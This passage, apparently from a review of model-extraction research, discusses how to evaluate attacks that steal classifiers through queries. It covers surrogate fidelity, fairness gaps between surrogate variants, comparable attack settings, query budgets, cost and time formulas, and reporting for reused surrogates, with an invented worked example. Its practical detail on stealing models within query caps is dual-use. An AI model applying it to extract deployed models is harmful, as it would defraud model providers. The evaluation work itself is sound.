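Scores also varied. For income, the Rashomon Capacity rose from 0.22 to 0.69 as dropout increased under one of the attacks. These figures appear to be in bits. If so, the capacity for two classes ranges from 0, when all variants give the same probabilities, to 1, when some are certain of one class and some of the other.

Ambiguity can only grow as researchers sample more variants, so the high figures are less alarming than they look. If each of 5,000 variants changed its answer for a different 0.02% of people, ambiguity would be 100% and discrepancy 0.02%. The results for addresses resemble this. Discrepancy is more useful for judging risk, since an attacker normally uses one surrogate at a time. By that measure, the variants were fairly similar, except on income.

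For the census tasks, Baltz and colleagues also compared how often white and Black people received a positive answer, both overall (statistical parity) and separately among people for whom that answer was correct (equal opportunity) or incorrect (predictive equality). A fourth measure, equalized odds, adds the gaps in equal opportunity and predictive equality. These gaps differed between variants, especially for income and employment. Someone who sells a stolen model could therefore treat a group of customers differently from the original provider without noticing any loss of fidelity.

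Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity does not make a surrogate interchangeable with its target. Their experiment supports this, but it can't show how much of the variation among surrogates is due to extraction, because they applied dropout only to the surrogates. A model trained on human labels might vary just as much under dropout. They also ran each attack only once per dataset, so the variants for each dataset are closely related versions of a single surrogate. Independently trained surrogates could differ more.

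A reused surrogate needs the same checks. A surrogate trained from old weights and one trained from scratch may reach equal fidelity but still make errors on different groups.

### Which attacks can be compared?

An attack that needs 5,000 queries isn't necessarily better than one that needs 50,000, because the first attacker may have had much better data. In their review of 47 papers on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only when the attackers start with the same knowledge. They define 24 settings, based on four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether or not the surrogate has the target's architecture.

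The 47 papers are spread unevenly across the settings, with at most 11 in any one setting and none in a quarter of them. Few papers study attackers who have images of the right kind from another source, though this may be the most realistic case for photographs.

Missing details also make the papers harder to compare. Only 7 of the 47 papers state whether the target was pretrained, and 18 state whether the surrogate was. No measure of success appears in all 47.

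Query counts have similar problems. An attack may need far fewer queries than its budget allows. If fidelity stops rising after 20,000 queries, a study with a budget of 50,000 should report both figures. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend counting any validation inputs that the target labelled, since those are queries too. To account for task difficulty, they divide the number of queries by the size of the target's training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, an attack with 10,000 queries uses 0.2 queries per training image and one with 20 million uses 400.

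They cite a survey of deployed models in which most could not be queried at all. Unlimited access was the second most common answer, but some models allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000 queries. Results at very small query budgets may therefore be more relevant to ordinary services than results at a million queries.

### Fidelity against queries

A single result, such as 78% fidelity after 10,000 queries, doesn't show whether the attacker could have stopped earlier or would gain by continuing. *SoK*, the survey of attacks that use explanations, recommends evaluating attacks that train a surrogate by plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity.

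The results in *Attackers Can Do Better* show why both are useful. The table gives the fidelity, in percent, of ResNet-18 surrogates of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The last column gives the results when active learning is used to choose from the generated images.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images, random | Generated images, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50 | 71.49 | 66.32 | 68.24 |
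| 5,000 | 88.54 | 82.24 | 69.52 | 72.66 |
| 10,000 | 91.01 | 84.69 | 73.40 | 78.55 |
| 20,000 | 92.40 | 87.52 | 76.19 | 78.79 |
| 45,000 | 93.40 | 89.64 | 77.28 | whole pool used |

To reach 82% fidelity, an attacker would need at most 1,000 queries with CIFAR-10 images or about 5,000 with CINIC-10 images. With randomly chosen generated images, 45,000 queries would not be enough.

The benefit of active learning can be measured as the gain in fidelity for a fixed number of queries or as the reduction in queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity. Active learning raised fidelity by 5 points at 10,000 queries and by less than 3 at 20,000. To reach 77% fidelity, the attacker needed fewer than 10,000 queries chosen by active learning, or nearly 45,000 random ones. When fidelity barely rises with additional queries, matching a small gain can take many more random queries.

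For the same reason, a little random variation can look like a large saving in queries. Surprisingly, 10,000 selected images did better than the whole pool of 45,000 they came from. Against the pretrained target, fidelity with random queries fell from 72.14% to 69.16% as the number of queries rose from 5,000 to 20,000, so results in these experiments can evidently be off by several points. Researchers should repeat each attack and report a range for the number of queries saved.

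### Money, time and later attacks

The number of queries is only part of an attacker's cost. If N is the number of queries, p the price of each answer, d the cost of obtaining each input and T the cost of training, the total is

N · (p + d) + T

T should include failed surrogates and the search for good training settings, both of which published costs usually leave out. Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers on commercial APIs sometimes report what the queries cost, but that there is no settled way to estimate the cost of building the original model. Without that estimate, it is hard to say whether stealing the model cost less than building it.

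Studies should report time separately, because an attacker can often pay to shorten training but may not be able to get around a daily query cap. A study could state how many days the attack would take with one account under a given cap.

When an attacker uses a surrogate to prepare another attack, the best measure of risk is how well that attack works on the target and how many queries it takes in total. Fidelity is a poor substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues made adversarial examples on some of their surrogates, and only 0% to 16% of them fooled the target. They think this was mainly because their method changes each image as little as possible.

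Transfer rates also depend heavily on the size of the permitted change, because larger changes fool models more easily. In 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared, the maximum ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 on their scale of perturbation size, so the papers' transfer rates can't be used to rank the attacks. A fair comparison would fix the method, the size of the change and the starting images. A membership inference attack might identify a few people with near certainty and do no better than chance on everyone else, so *SoK* recommends reporting the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly labels at most 1% of non-members as members.

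### Reporting the effect of reuse

A study of surrogate reuse needs some further details, because part of the work happened before the new queries began.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Earlier queries | The size of every earlier query set, including sets that other people collected |
| All queries | The running total, with validation inputs and repeated queries |
| What the attacker reused | Weights, stored answers, the choice of inputs, or a combination |
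| Fresh surrogate | Its fidelity after the same total number of queries |
| Target | Its accuracy, version and the dates of each query set |
| Output | Separate results for labels, scores, explanations or text |
| Access | The caps, the number of accounts and any identity checks |

*SoK* measures the contribution of explanations by running the same attack with and without them, while keeping the attacker's knowledge and query budget fixed. The same approach works for reuse. If the old query set has n₁ queries and the new one has n₂, the gain is

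G = F_reused(n₁ + n₂) − F_fresh(n₁ + n₂)

Here F is fidelity on the same test inputs. The fresh surrogate is the pooled control described earlier, trained on n₁ + n₂ answers to randomly chosen inputs.

Suppose an attacker has a surrogate with 80% fidelity and 20,000 labels from an earlier project, which also used 1,000 queries on validation inputs. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose 5,000 new queries and reaches 86% fidelity. Training a fresh surrogate to 86% fidelity on randomly chosen inputs takes 29,000 queries, including the 1,000 for the same validation inputs. The table assumes a price of $10 per thousand queries and a cap of 1,000 queries a day. All the numbers are invented.

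| What the study counts | Queries | Cost | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New queries only | 5,000 | $50 | 5 |
| All queries for the reused surrogate | 26,000 | $260 | 26 |
| All queries for the fresh surrogate | 29,000 | $290 | 29 |

If only the new queries are counted, reuse appears to reduce the number of queries by 83%, from 29,000 to 5,000. When the earlier queries are also counted, reuse saves 3,000 queries, or about 10%.

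The smaller number is still useful if the study labels it clearly. A provider about to limit each customer to 10,000 queries needs to know that someone with 20,000 stored answers could complete an extraction with 5,000 more. And if the attacker uses the first query set in several later projects, counting all 21,000 earlier queries toward each project would overstate the total.

Results for labels and scores should be reported in separate rows, because reusing a surrogate could help with one and not the other, and an average would hide this. Access rules matter because even a small reduction in queries can determine whether an attacker finishes before the target changes. If the provider in this example replaced the target every 28 days, an attacker could finish the 26 days of queries for the reused surrogate between two replacements, but not the 29 days for the fresh one.
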